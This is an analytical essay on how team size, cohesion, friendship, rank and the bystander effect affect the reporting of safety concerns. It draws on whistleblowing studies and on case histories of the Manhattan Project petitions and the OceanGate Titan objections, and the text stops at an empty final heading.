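NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 internal reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest yet. At that rate, an organisation of 5,000 would receive about 80 reports a year, and a laboratory of ten would receive one every six years. If reports arrive independently, the laboratory has about a 60% chance of going three years without any, even if its staff are as willing to speak up as people elsewhere. A few years without reports is therefore very poor evidence either that a small laboratory has no problems or that its staff are frightened.

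Miceli and Near (1988), in *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing*, avoided this difficulty by looking only at people who had observed wrongdoing. They analysed existing survey data from 22 organisations to see which observers had reported it. Observers in larger work groups were more likely to have reported. So were those who held professional positions, had long service, had recently been recognised for good performance, or worked for an organisation that others considered responsive to complaints.

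However, the finding concerns the number of immediate colleagues in a work group, so it is weak evidence about an employer's total headcount. A ministry with 50,000 staff may divide them into teams of six, while everyone in a start-up of 25 may belong to one group. Larger groups might help because they are more likely to contain an ally, or because it is harder to guess who made the complaint. The other factors listed are also relevant to laboratories, since they describe people with a secure position and a good reputation. A young laboratory has nobody with long service, though most of its staff may be professionals who like their work.

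### Reporting a member of one's own team

Headcount doesn't measure how attached people are to the colleagues they might report. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) argued that members of a close team are reluctant to report a teammate because they protect one another, but that reporting someone outside the team is safer for them because they expect their teammates to back them up.

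Bergemann and Aven tested this with a 2010 survey of US federal employees, which produced 42,020 usable responses. About 9% of respondents had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. After they excluded unclear cases, such as people who had told only a co-worker, 2,901 witnesses remained, 54% of whom had reported what they knew to someone with authority to act. That is far below the rates in the 2020 survey, which asked about 26 kinds of misconduct and counted reports of any of them. Reporting rates evidently depend on the question, so comparisons are safer within a survey than between surveys.

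The measure of cohesion was how strongly the witness agreed, on a five-point scale, that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork. The table gives the estimated chance that a witness at each end of the scale reported the wrongdoing.

| Where the wrongdoer worked | Least cohesive teams | Most cohesive teams |
|---|---|---|
| In the witness's own team | 61% | 48% |
| Elsewhere in the government | 42% | 59% |

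The pattern barely changed when Bergemann and Aven accounted for the type of wrongdoing, its cost and its frequency. Reverse causation is a more awkward possibility, because reporting a teammate could easily ruin the cooperation that the survey later measured. Bergemann and Aven therefore repeated the analysis without the people who had faced hostility or reprisals for reporting, and again using only reporters whose identity had stayed secret. The result held both times, which makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule it out.

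In an experiment, Bergemann and Aven randomly assigned American workers recruited online to read about a close or a divided team, and about wrongdoing by a team member or an outsider. Among the 294 who correctly remembered where the wrongdoer worked, those who read about a close team were again less willing to report a teammate and more willing to report an outsider. The increase for outsiders was less certain than the decrease for teammates.

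The effects were much smaller when 33,755 of the federal employees answered hypothetical questions about how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer. Answers differed between the least and most cohesive teams in the predicted directions, but by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of each person's own answers. Perhaps loyalty matters little until there is a real colleague to protect. Or the larger differences among actual witnesses may partly reflect something other than cohesion.

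If the estimates for actual witnesses are roughly right, the effect of closeness depends on headcount. Let f be the share of wrongdoing in which a member of the witness's own team is involved. The overall chance of a report is then

48f + 59(1 − f) per cent in the most cohesive teams, and

61f + 42(1 − f) per cent in the least cohesive.

The two are equal when f is about 0.57. Among the federal witnesses f was 0.51, so cohesion made almost no difference overall, with 53% reporting in the closest teams and 52% in the least close. In a laboratory of ten people that works as a single team, f is 1, and cohesion reduces reporting from 61% to 48%. If the objector belongs to a small team in a large organisation, and most of the decisions that worry them come from elsewhere so that f is 0.1, cohesion increases reporting from 44% to 58%.

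This calculation extrapolates a long way from figures on government departments, but its reasoning seems sound. A close safety team inside a large company can support a member who objects to what the product division is doing. A small laboratory has no separate product division, and whoever made the decision is probably one of the objector's close colleagues. Close-knit teams may therefore help dissent in a large organisation but hinder it in a very small one.

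The study has two limitations that affect how far this applies to safety objections. It did not separate wrongdoing for personal gain from wrongdoing on the organisation's behalf. Someone who fakes expenses is easier to regard as a traitor to the team than someone who cuts a test short so that the team can meet a deadline. It also could not observe informal correction. Members of a close team may tell a colleague to stop, and nobody files a report if the colleague does. In a laboratory of ten, the person responsible may be the head of the laboratory, and a quiet word with them would count as voice. Low rates of formal reporting may therefore exaggerate how silent close groups are.

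### Friends and superiors

Members of a small laboratory are more likely to be friends, and fewer ranks tend to separate them. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, found that these two kinds of closeness have opposing effects on whistleblowing. An earlier review by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) had concluded, surprisingly, that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were close to them. Batolas and colleagues suspected that the review had confused friendship with closeness in rank.

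The meta-analysis pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. In nearly all of them, participants were randomly assigned to read about wrongdoing by someone close or distant, then rated how likely they would be to report it. The effects below are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a negative figure means closeness made people less willing to report.

| Kind of closeness | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes pooled |
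|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (such as friend or liked colleague) | −0.46 | −0.64 to −0.27 | 16 |
| In rank (such as peer rather than superior) | +0.34 | +0.23 to +0.46 | 7 |

If the answers follow a normal distribution, the first figure means that a random person who read about a distant wrongdoer would be more willing to report than a random person who read about a close one about 63% of the time. For rank, someone who read about a peer would be more willing than someone who read about a boss about 60% of the time. These are moderate tendencies, and many people in the experiments would have reported a friend or a boss.

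The effect of rank was consistent across the experiments, but the effect of personal closeness varied widely. The closeness effect was −1.34 among cadets at the Philippine Military Academy and −0.63 at the US Air Force Academy, where loyalty to comrades is part of the training, but only −0.14 among auditors at large accounting firms in Singapore. One pair of researchers found an effect of −1.17 when comparing a family member with a fellow student. They found an effect of only −0.12 when comparing a close colleague with a less close one, in a story where the colleague was exaggerating how well a device detected cancer in children. The two stories differed in other ways, so the relationship may not explain all of the difference.

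In one experiment particularly relevant to laboratories, software engineers read about a failing project whose team leader had asked everyone to hide its condition from senior management. Personal closeness reduced their willingness to report by 0.61 standard deviations. In another experiment, graduate students given a case of falsified research data were more willing to report a peer than a superior (+0.39).

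The pooled figures don't show that the effects of the two kinds of closeness can be added together, and Batolas and colleagues list their interplay as a question for future research. The sum of the two averages, −0.12, therefore doesn't establish that a small, friendly laboratory with a flat hierarchy is at a slight disadvantage. A more basic problem is that the benefit of closeness in rank comes from comparing peers with superiors, and the founder of a ten-person laboratory is still a superior who can dismiss people. Friendship with the founder fully discourages an objector, who gets little of the encouragement that equal rank would give. A flat hierarchy helps mainly when the person at fault is another researcher.

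All of these were statements of intention by people who risked nothing by saying they would report. Real friendships also involve years of favours, which a paragraph of instructions can hardly reproduce. The true effect of friendship could therefore be stronger than −0.46. However, only the federal survey records witnesses' own decisions, and it measured team spirit rather than friendship.

### When several people know the same thing

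The research on closeness treats a witness as deciding alone. Often, though, several people have noticed the same problem, and the bystander effect may lead each of them to leave it to the others. Barleben and O’Mahony’s *Bystander Effect* traces interest in the effect to the murder of Kitty Genovese outside her apartment building in the 1960s, when neighbours were thought to have heard her cries for help. Bibb Latané and John Darley then studied how the presence of other people affects helping in emergencies, and in 1968 published an account based on the diffusion of responsibility.

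Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The voice bystander effect* that the bystander effect also occurs when employees know of a problem that their managers do not. They ran three studies.

1. In a Fortune 500 electronics company, they surveyed 132 employees and 25 managers who worked together in teams.
2. In a laboratory, they placed 163 undergraduates in a small hierarchy.
3. Online, they gave 440 American workers a scenario to read.

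In all three studies, people were less willing to speak up when they believed that others had the same information, and they felt less responsible for passing it on. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that this remained true after controlling for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they expected it to do any good. That distinguishes the bystander effect from fear of retaliation. An anti-retaliation policy would not prompt an employee to speak up if they are comfortable with the manager but assume that somebody else has already mentioned the problem.

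Hussain and colleagues argued that the effect should be strongest when an employee's colleagues get on well with the manager, because those colleagues could easily raise the matter themselves. If all ten members of a small laboratory watched the same test fail and all are on good terms with the founder, each can reasonably assume that one of the other nine will bring it up. A technician in a large, compartmentalised company who alone has seen an odd reading cannot make that assumption. Headcount therefore does not determine how many people know about a problem, and a small open laboratory may have more bystanders to a given problem than a large secretive one.

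The finding also suggests that a colleague who knows about the problem but has said nothing makes a witness less likely to report it, at least until the two of them talk about it. Asch's partners, by contrast, reduced conformity by giving their answers aloud. Miceli and Near's finding that members of larger work groups report more can be reconciled with a bystander effect if most people in a large group haven't seen what the witness saw, or if the comfort of having allies outweighs the temptation to wait for someone else to report.

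A drop in each person's willingness does not mean that managers are less likely to hear of the problem. The formula for finding at least one ally works here too. If n people know about the problem and each speaks up with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If three people know of a problem and each speaks up with probability 0.3, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. If thirty people know and each speaks up with probability 0.05, the chance is 79%, even though each person is only one-sixth as likely to speak. The table adds two less favourable cases for the larger group. It also shows the chance that two or more people speak, which matters because a lone objector is much easier to resist or wear down. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

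| People who know | Chance that each speaks | At least one speaks | At least two speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 30 | 5% | 79% | 45% |
| 30 | 3% | 60% | 23% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% | 4% |

The larger group is less likely than the smaller one to inform the manager only if each person's chance of speaking drops below about 3.5%, which is between an eighth and a ninth of the chance in the smaller group. Hussain and colleagues showed that people are less likely to speak up when others share their knowledge, but not that the effect is anywhere near this large when the number who know rises from three to thirty.

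In the 2020 survey, 65% of people who witnessed a health or safety violation in small organisations reported it, against 60% in large ones. By the same arithmetic, if one person sees a violation in a small organisation and four see one in a large organisation, the chance that somebody reports it is 65% in the first and 97% in the second. The number of witnesses would then matter far more than the difference in their willingness to report it.

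All of these figures, like the calculation about allies, rest on the weak assumption that people are independent of one another. Thirty people who work for the same intimidating manager are likely to be silent together. If there is a 40% chance that the manager has frightened them all into silence, the 79% falls to 47%, which is below the figure for three people who are free to speak. Silence can also spread without fear, since each person who sees that nobody else is worried has some reason to think there is nothing to worry about.

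A manager may also give less weight to a single objection from a larger group. One objector among three engineers is a third of the people who know the system. If one of thirty objects and the others say nothing, the manager may conclude that the other twenty-nine disagree with the objection, although most of them may have been waiting for somebody else to speak. Asking each engineer separately would remove the reason for waiting. That takes a few minutes with three engineers, but with thirty somebody has to make it part of the procedure.

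## The Manhattan Project: Chicago and Los Alamos, 1944–1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It ran several laboratories under one army general, Leslie Groves. Scientists at two of them responded very differently to the prospect of using the bomb on Japan. At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had built the first nuclear reactor, scientists wrote a report against a surprise attack, voted on the alternatives and petitioned the president. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed and assembled the bombs, one scientist left, about twenty people held a meeting, and the petition never circulated.

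The Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories each probably employed well over a thousand people at their wartime peaks, counting technicians and support staff. The only firm figure for scientists comes from Chicago's vote, in which 150 people took part. Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, put the turnout at about two thirds of the academic staff outside two sections, which implies roughly 225 people. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives the number as about 250. Los Alamos held no vote, so it has no comparable figure.

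The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, was a small group in Washington. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) lists seven members, including the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the next secretary of state, James Byrnes. Counting George Harrison, who chaired the committee in Stimson's absence, would make eight. A four-member Scientific Panel advised the committee. It included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Chicago work, so objectors at each laboratory had to deal with a leader who was also advising the government.

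### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton briefed his staff the next day, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, but it isn't clear how much he told them. Byers thinks he described the committee without revealing what it would advise, while according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he reported its conclusions. Seven scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, then wrote their own report, dated 11 June.

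Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued mainly from the danger of an arms race. Physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. A bigger stockpile would not make the country safe, because an enemy could still destroy its main cities in a surprise attack. Protection required an international agreement, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.

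The seven therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They would have allowed an attack on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to delay even the demonstration, so that the race would start later. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This estimate was about right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

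Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken the report's effect. In the memo, Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter within days and claimed, wrongly in Byers's view, that the report had left out two considerations. American Diplomacy's *false dissenters* (2001) goes further and traces the myth that the Chicago scientists opposed any atomic attack to Compton. Exaggerating a warning in this way can do as much damage as softening it, because an absolute objection is easier to dismiss than a conditional one.

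On 16 June, Oppenheimer, Compton and the panel's two other members answered in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Franck Report came close to success, if success means getting a reasoned answer, because qualified people considered its main proposal and gave a reason for rejecting it. However, they addressed their answer to the committee and classified it top secret. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, later spoke of a "soundproof wall". It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the Franck Report, and his committee had settled its advice ten days before the report's date.

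A military censor later inked over parts of every copy. The censor turned a warning not to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone" into a milder phrase about tactics and removed one entire sentence.

Distance from the decision-makers was only part of the problem. That spring the physicist Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had taken his arguments to Byrnes in person. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, and refused to pass Szilard's memo to President Truman. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a record of General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, warning on 29 May of the "opprobrium" that an ill-considered attack might bring. Three days later, the committee recommended using the bomb anyway.

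### The Chicago poll

In July 1945, Compton asked Daniels to find out what the Chicago scientists wanted. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) wrote that he delivered the questions to eight section chiefs, who were to show them individually to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. The printed memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely, since JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July.

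| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
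| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In the poll, only 15% wanted to leave the method to military judgement, and 72% chose some demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean bombing an isolated base or something similar to what happened at Hiroshima. If that option counts as military use, 61% accepted an attack on Japan without a prior demonstration elsewhere, so the same poll could have been quoted either to reassure Washington or to alarm it.

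The polling procedure dealt with the bystander effect rather well, and it shows that a laboratory can ask hundreds of scientists individually for their views in an afternoon. Daniels reported the totals to Compton, but there is no sign that they changed anyone's mind in Washington.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It attracted 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard rewrote it to broaden its support. The final version, *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Dropping the absolute demand brought a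 net gain of only 11 signatures, for a total of 70 including Szilard's.

The signers ranged from an assistant director, Walter Bartky, to research assistants and a technician. Only two of the Franck Report's seven authors, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed, and Franck himself did not. But there is little sign in the numbers that fear kept people from signing. In the earlier secret ballot, 58 people chose options that ruled out using the bomb on Japan immediately, and 70 people signed their names to a roughly similar position. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the poll excluded the Argonne Laboratory, where at least one signer worked.

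Szilard sent the first version of the petition to colleagues at other sites with a cover letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. In it, he admitted that the petition had little chance of influencing events, but he wanted scientists to be on record. He told them that they risked the displeasure of the project's leaders but not their lives or liberty. Many people at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee signed before the military stopped the petition, arguing that the text was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed.

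Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, Kenneth Nichols and then Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. The managers in the earlier calculation lost warnings at random, whereas Groves opposed the petition. The rule about official channels ensured that it reached him, and he could then delay it until it no longer mattered.

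Even if the petition had reached Truman, it might have come too late. Burr notes that historians disagree about whether Truman made a real decision to use the bomb. Some think he chose between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use it, and Robert Norris argues that he decided only not to override existing plans.

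Szilard remained free, though Groves looked for grounds to punish him. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard two years earlier, hoping to learn that Szilard had revealed secrets. The adviser's reply gave Groves nothing he could use. The other signers had less protection because most were not famous. According to the museum, few of them kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others still had moral objections.

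Army files also contain two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lists alone do not prove it, and many people left the project after the war for ordinary reasons.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

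Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the work because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Later that year, he learned that Germany had abandoned its own project and asked to leave.

Rotblat did not take his objection to Oppenheimer. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he explained that he answered to James Chadwick, the head of the British team, and needed the intelligence officers' permission to leave. They had a thick file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in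 Poland. They gave him a party, and he left before Christmas 1944.

Rotblat's colleagues therefore did not know why he left. He said the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and that some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the bomb.

Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than this account suggests. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that the biographer Andrew Brown thinks the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was worried about foreign scientists taking secrets home, and Rotblat had refused British citizenship, so it suited Chadwick to remove him. Rotblat warned that his published account left out personal matters of some importance. If Brown is right, Rotblat could still have objected to the work, but his departure would be weaker evidence of how the laboratory treated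 someone who resigned on principle.

### Oppenheimer and the discussions of the bomb's use

Rotblat also remembered evening discussions at which twenty or so people debated politics but said little about the bomb. Robert Wilson, who led the research division, raised the subject directly in early 1945 by putting up notices for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled Oppenheimer warning him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway and invited Oppenheimer, who came and dominated the discussion.

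About twenty people met to ask why they were still building a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten. Oppenheimer pointed out that the United Nations would soon hold its founding conference. The group concluded that it should finish and demonstrate the bomb, because a peace settlement made in ignorance of such a weapon would be worse. This was a serious argument, and Wilson seems to have accepted it. The group thus endorsed the work it had met to question, and nobody sent an objection to Washington.

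The evidence that Oppenheimer stopped Szilard's petition is more doubtful. The physicist Edward Teller, who was to collect signatures at Los Alamos, said decades later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business exerting political pressure. But Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, gave his own reasons for declining and did not mention Oppenheimer. He was not convinced by Szilard's objections, thought that using the bomb in combat might help persuade people that another war would be fatal, and denied that building it gave scientists a right to decide how it was used.

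Both accounts could be true, since the last of these reasons is close to what Teller says Oppenheimer told him. Teller was also unlikely to complain about the director in a letter from a secret laboratory. Still, he wrote the letter at the time, and his later account puts the blame on someone else. Word of the petition did spread. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought it was a good idea but believed the military had already made up its mind.

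### Why Chicago objected more

Groves enforced compartmentalisation throughout the project, which limited dissent by keeping many employees from knowing they were helping to make a bomb. It also kept potential allies apart. Byers quotes John Simpson, then a young Chicago physicist, who had not known that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the questions that troubled him. The army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway.

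But compartmentalisation does not explain the contrast with Los Alamos, where scientists designing the bomb must have known about it. Rotblat attended a regular council at which section heads discussed the bomb's design. Wilson visited Chicago about once a month as a courier and was free to tell colleagues at each laboratory what those at the other were saying about a demonstration. If dissent depended only on knowing about the weapon, there should have been at least as much dissent at Los Alamos as at Chicago.

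Oppenheimer's authority is a better explanation. Rotblat recalled that people regarded him as almost a god, and Wilson said that he felt a foot taller in his presence. Oppenheimer also dominated Wilson's meeting, much as directive leaders in the groupthink experiments discouraged people from sharing facts. However, these recollections date from decades later, and Compton, who also had authority and disagreed with his objectors, let them write, asked for a poll and forwarded their documents with unfavourable comments. Oppenheimer seems to have persuaded people before they wrote anything down. Neither laboratory changed the decision, but only Chicago left a formal objection in the government's files.

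Isolation and shared life at Los Alamos could have made dissent harder. Scientists lived behind a guarded fence and spent their evenings and Sundays with their colleagues, whereas the Chicago laboratory was part of a university in a large city. Yet the best-documented discussion at Los Alamos came from a close-knit group. Wilson had brought his team from Princeton, and it had a reputation for complaining, even about the lack of sidewalks. He felt that this reputation gave the team a responsibility to speak. As with the close teams in the federal survey, cohesion may have helped Wilson's group to question the wider organisation, even if the closeness of the whole settlement discouraged others from doing so.

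The difference in workload probably mattered a lot. According to Byers, Chicago had largely solved its main problems and its scientists had begun to discuss nuclear energy after the war, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Some of Rotblat's colleagues similarly wanted to see the test before debating the bomb's use. Wilson still held his meeting, but the rush could help explain why nobody followed it up with a report or a petition.

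Chicago also had Szilard, who lobbied Byrnes, helped to write the Franck Report and organised the petition, so much of the laboratory's record of dissent depends on one unusually persistent person. The surviving record may also exaggerate the contrast with Los Alamos. A thesis by Eilbert traces how historians, notably those working from the University of Chicago's archives, came to see the Chicago laboratory as uniquely favourable to campaigners against an arms race. Conversations at Los Alamos that produced no document are much harder to recover.

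Comparing Chicago with Los Alamos cannot isolate the effect of size, because there are only two laboratories and they differed in many other ways. Both were large organisations under the same general, and the same small committee in Washington advised on the use of the weapon. But their staff differed in workload, leadership, living conditions and distance from the finished weapon, and any of these could have produced the difference in dissent even if the laboratories had been the same size. A fairer test would include a laboratory of fifty people with a similar director and deadline.

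## OceanGate: safety objections in a small engineering company

OceanGate was a company in Washington State that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. The people who raised safety objections there personally knew the decision-maker, co-founder and chief executive Stockton Rush, whereas the Manhattan Project scientists were objecting to a decision that a committee hundreds of miles away was helping to make. On 18 June 2023, OceanGate's experimental submersible, Titan, imploded about 3,300 metres down, killing all five people aboard, including Rush, who was piloting it.

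The fullest account is the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). The board heard 26 witnesses in public. According to the report, OceanGate once employed over 30 people, but the number later fell and contractors took over essential roles. The report gives no date for this peak, so the headcount at the time of any particular objection is uncertain, though it was probably a few dozen at most.

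OceanGate resembled a research laboratory in several ways. Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical metal hulls, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate's Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, which was lighter and held more people. After a scale model imploded in a test, Rush (2015) wrote in *Letter to Stakeholders* that failed tests still produce useful data and that setbacks would continue because the company was "pushing the envelope of materials science". The head of a young laboratory might say something similar. Rush also had the final say on engineering, and no classification society (an independent body that checks vessels against engineering standards) ever certified Titan.

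OceanGate is only partly comparable to a research lab. By 2022 a seat on a Titanic dive cost $250,000, and OceanGate spent the fees on running costs, so it was under pressure to keep diving. One former director told the inquiry that the company offered "very little in the way of science", as Sanchez and Hurley reported for CNN. OceanGate's objectors could also cite written standards and decades of experience in submersible engineering, an advantage that someone objecting to an entirely new kind of experiment may not have.

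### Lochridge's inspection and dismissal

David Lochridge, the former director quoted above, joined OceanGate in early 2016 to run its marine operations. He had more than 25 years of experience in subsea work and was responsible for the safety of crew and clients. He was soon caught up in a feud between the operations and engineering teams, which a later head of engineering told the Marine Board "didn't talk. They hated each other." The engineers kept information about the new submersible to themselves. Mutual dislike had produced something similar to the compartmentalisation that Groves used an army to enforce, in a company of only a few dozen people.

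As the engineers prepared to hand Titan over to the operations team, Rush asked Lochridge to inspect it. According to court filings described by Fortune (2023), he called Lochridge "the best man for the job". Lochridge's report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and advised against any trials of the submersible until OceanGate had dealt with them. One of his main concerns was the viewport. In an email in the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's case file (OSHA, 2018), he wrote that the manufacturer had certified the viewport only to 1,000 metres, while OceanGate planned to take it to 4,000.

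Lochridge sent the report to Rush, as well as to the chief operating officer and the heads of human resources, engineering and operations. The next day, he and Rush met for just over two hours with the chief operating officer, the engineering director and someone from human resources, and Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes a part of the transcript in which Rush added that there had to be "some confidence in senior management" and that not everybody at Boeing gets to sign off on the engineering.

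Rush could hardly give every employee a veto, but Lochridge was the person responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, and Rush had asked him to do the inspection.

OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January, according to the Marine Board, although he dated the dismissal to the day of the meeting. The termination letter said that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull and that dismissal was the only option. Rush, the chief executive, had received the objection within a day, in writing and in Lochridge's own words. Five people discussed it, but Rush alone made the decision.

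The inspection report led to a two-hour argument, but the Marine Board found that OceanGate never formally responded to the report or acted on it. In June 2018, the company sent the hull to 4,000 metres with nobody aboard, six months before Rush took it almost as deep alone. The test was a sensible precaution, but nothing connects it to Lochridge's objection.

### The complaint and the lawsuit

On 6 February 2018, Lochridge complained to OSHA under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. OSHA could investigate his dismissal, but only the Coast Guard could investigate the submersible. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case on 26 February, but forensic examiners later concluded that the officer never received the message. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

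In March, OceanGate asked Lochridge to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. He refused, and the company threatened to sue. OSHA staff recognised this as a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it. Washington State had no law against such suits at the time, because its supreme court had struck one down in 2015. An OSHA lawyer thought the suit could count as further retaliation, but wrote that the facts alleged in OceanGate's response "do give me some pause". OSHA never established whether those allegations were true.

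OceanGate sued Lochridge and his wife that summer, accusing him among other things of sharing confidential information with OSHA, and he countersued. Months later, they reached a settlement that required him to drop the countersuit and withdraw his OSHA complaint, according to GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing*. He withdrew the complaint in December, ten months after filing, and said that he and his wife simply wanted the ordeal to be over.

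The investigator had a large backlog, and the Marine Board states that OSHA never began investigating after receiving evidence from both sides. OSHA disputes this. It said in a statement carried in The Pulse of NH's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had ‘no confidence’ in development of Titan sub* that it had opened an investigation, interviewed Lochridge, followed the normal timeline and promptly referred his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. Nobody from the government examined the hull, and the two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as an investigation.

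The Marine Board called this a missed opportunity and thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic expeditions. Lochridge's warning got through his small company intact but was lost between two large agencies, OSHA and the Coast Guard. OSHA now sends such reports to a shared Coast Guard inbox that duty staff monitor around the clock.

### Other people who objected

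Lochridge had some support. He told OSHA that the head of human resources, who was also training as a pilot, had resigned over the same safety concerns and Lochridge's dismissal, and was willing to talk to investigators. He also told the Marine Board that other experienced submersible pilots had raised similar concerns. This fits the earlier calculation, which would give an objector in a company of 30 about a 77% chance of having at least one ally. But none of these allies could overrule Rush, and the best placed of them left within weeks.

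He had far more potential allies outside the company. In March 2018, members of the submersible industry drafted a letter to Rush through the Marine Technology Society's submersibles committee. The letter expressed "unanimous concern" that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic (Marine Technology Society, 2018). The Marine Board counted more than 20 signatories, while *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*, a New York Times article carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reported more than three dozen. Either group was probably about as large as OceanGate's entire staff.

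The society never formally sent the letter because its leaders thought this would break its rules, but Rush received a draft and telephoned Will Kohnen, the committee's chairman. "We agreed to disagree," Kohnen said in Interaksyon's *Experts raised safety concerns about missing Titanic submersible in 2018*. In Asch's experiments, a single partner made it much easier to resist a majority. Dozens of experts agreed with the objector at OceanGate, but they had to persuade Rush, who was free to ignore them.

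Objections inside the company began before Lochridge's report and continued after he left. In 2017, an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that carrying paying passengers on the planned dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush planned to avoid American jurisdiction and had said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him. In 2022, a contractor complained about the tracking system and passed on passengers' reports of a loud bang during a dive. One of OceanGate's directors replied that the contractor had a "bad attitude", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. The hull's strain readings had shifted after that dive, but OceanGate failed to recognise what the shift meant.

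### The objection that worked

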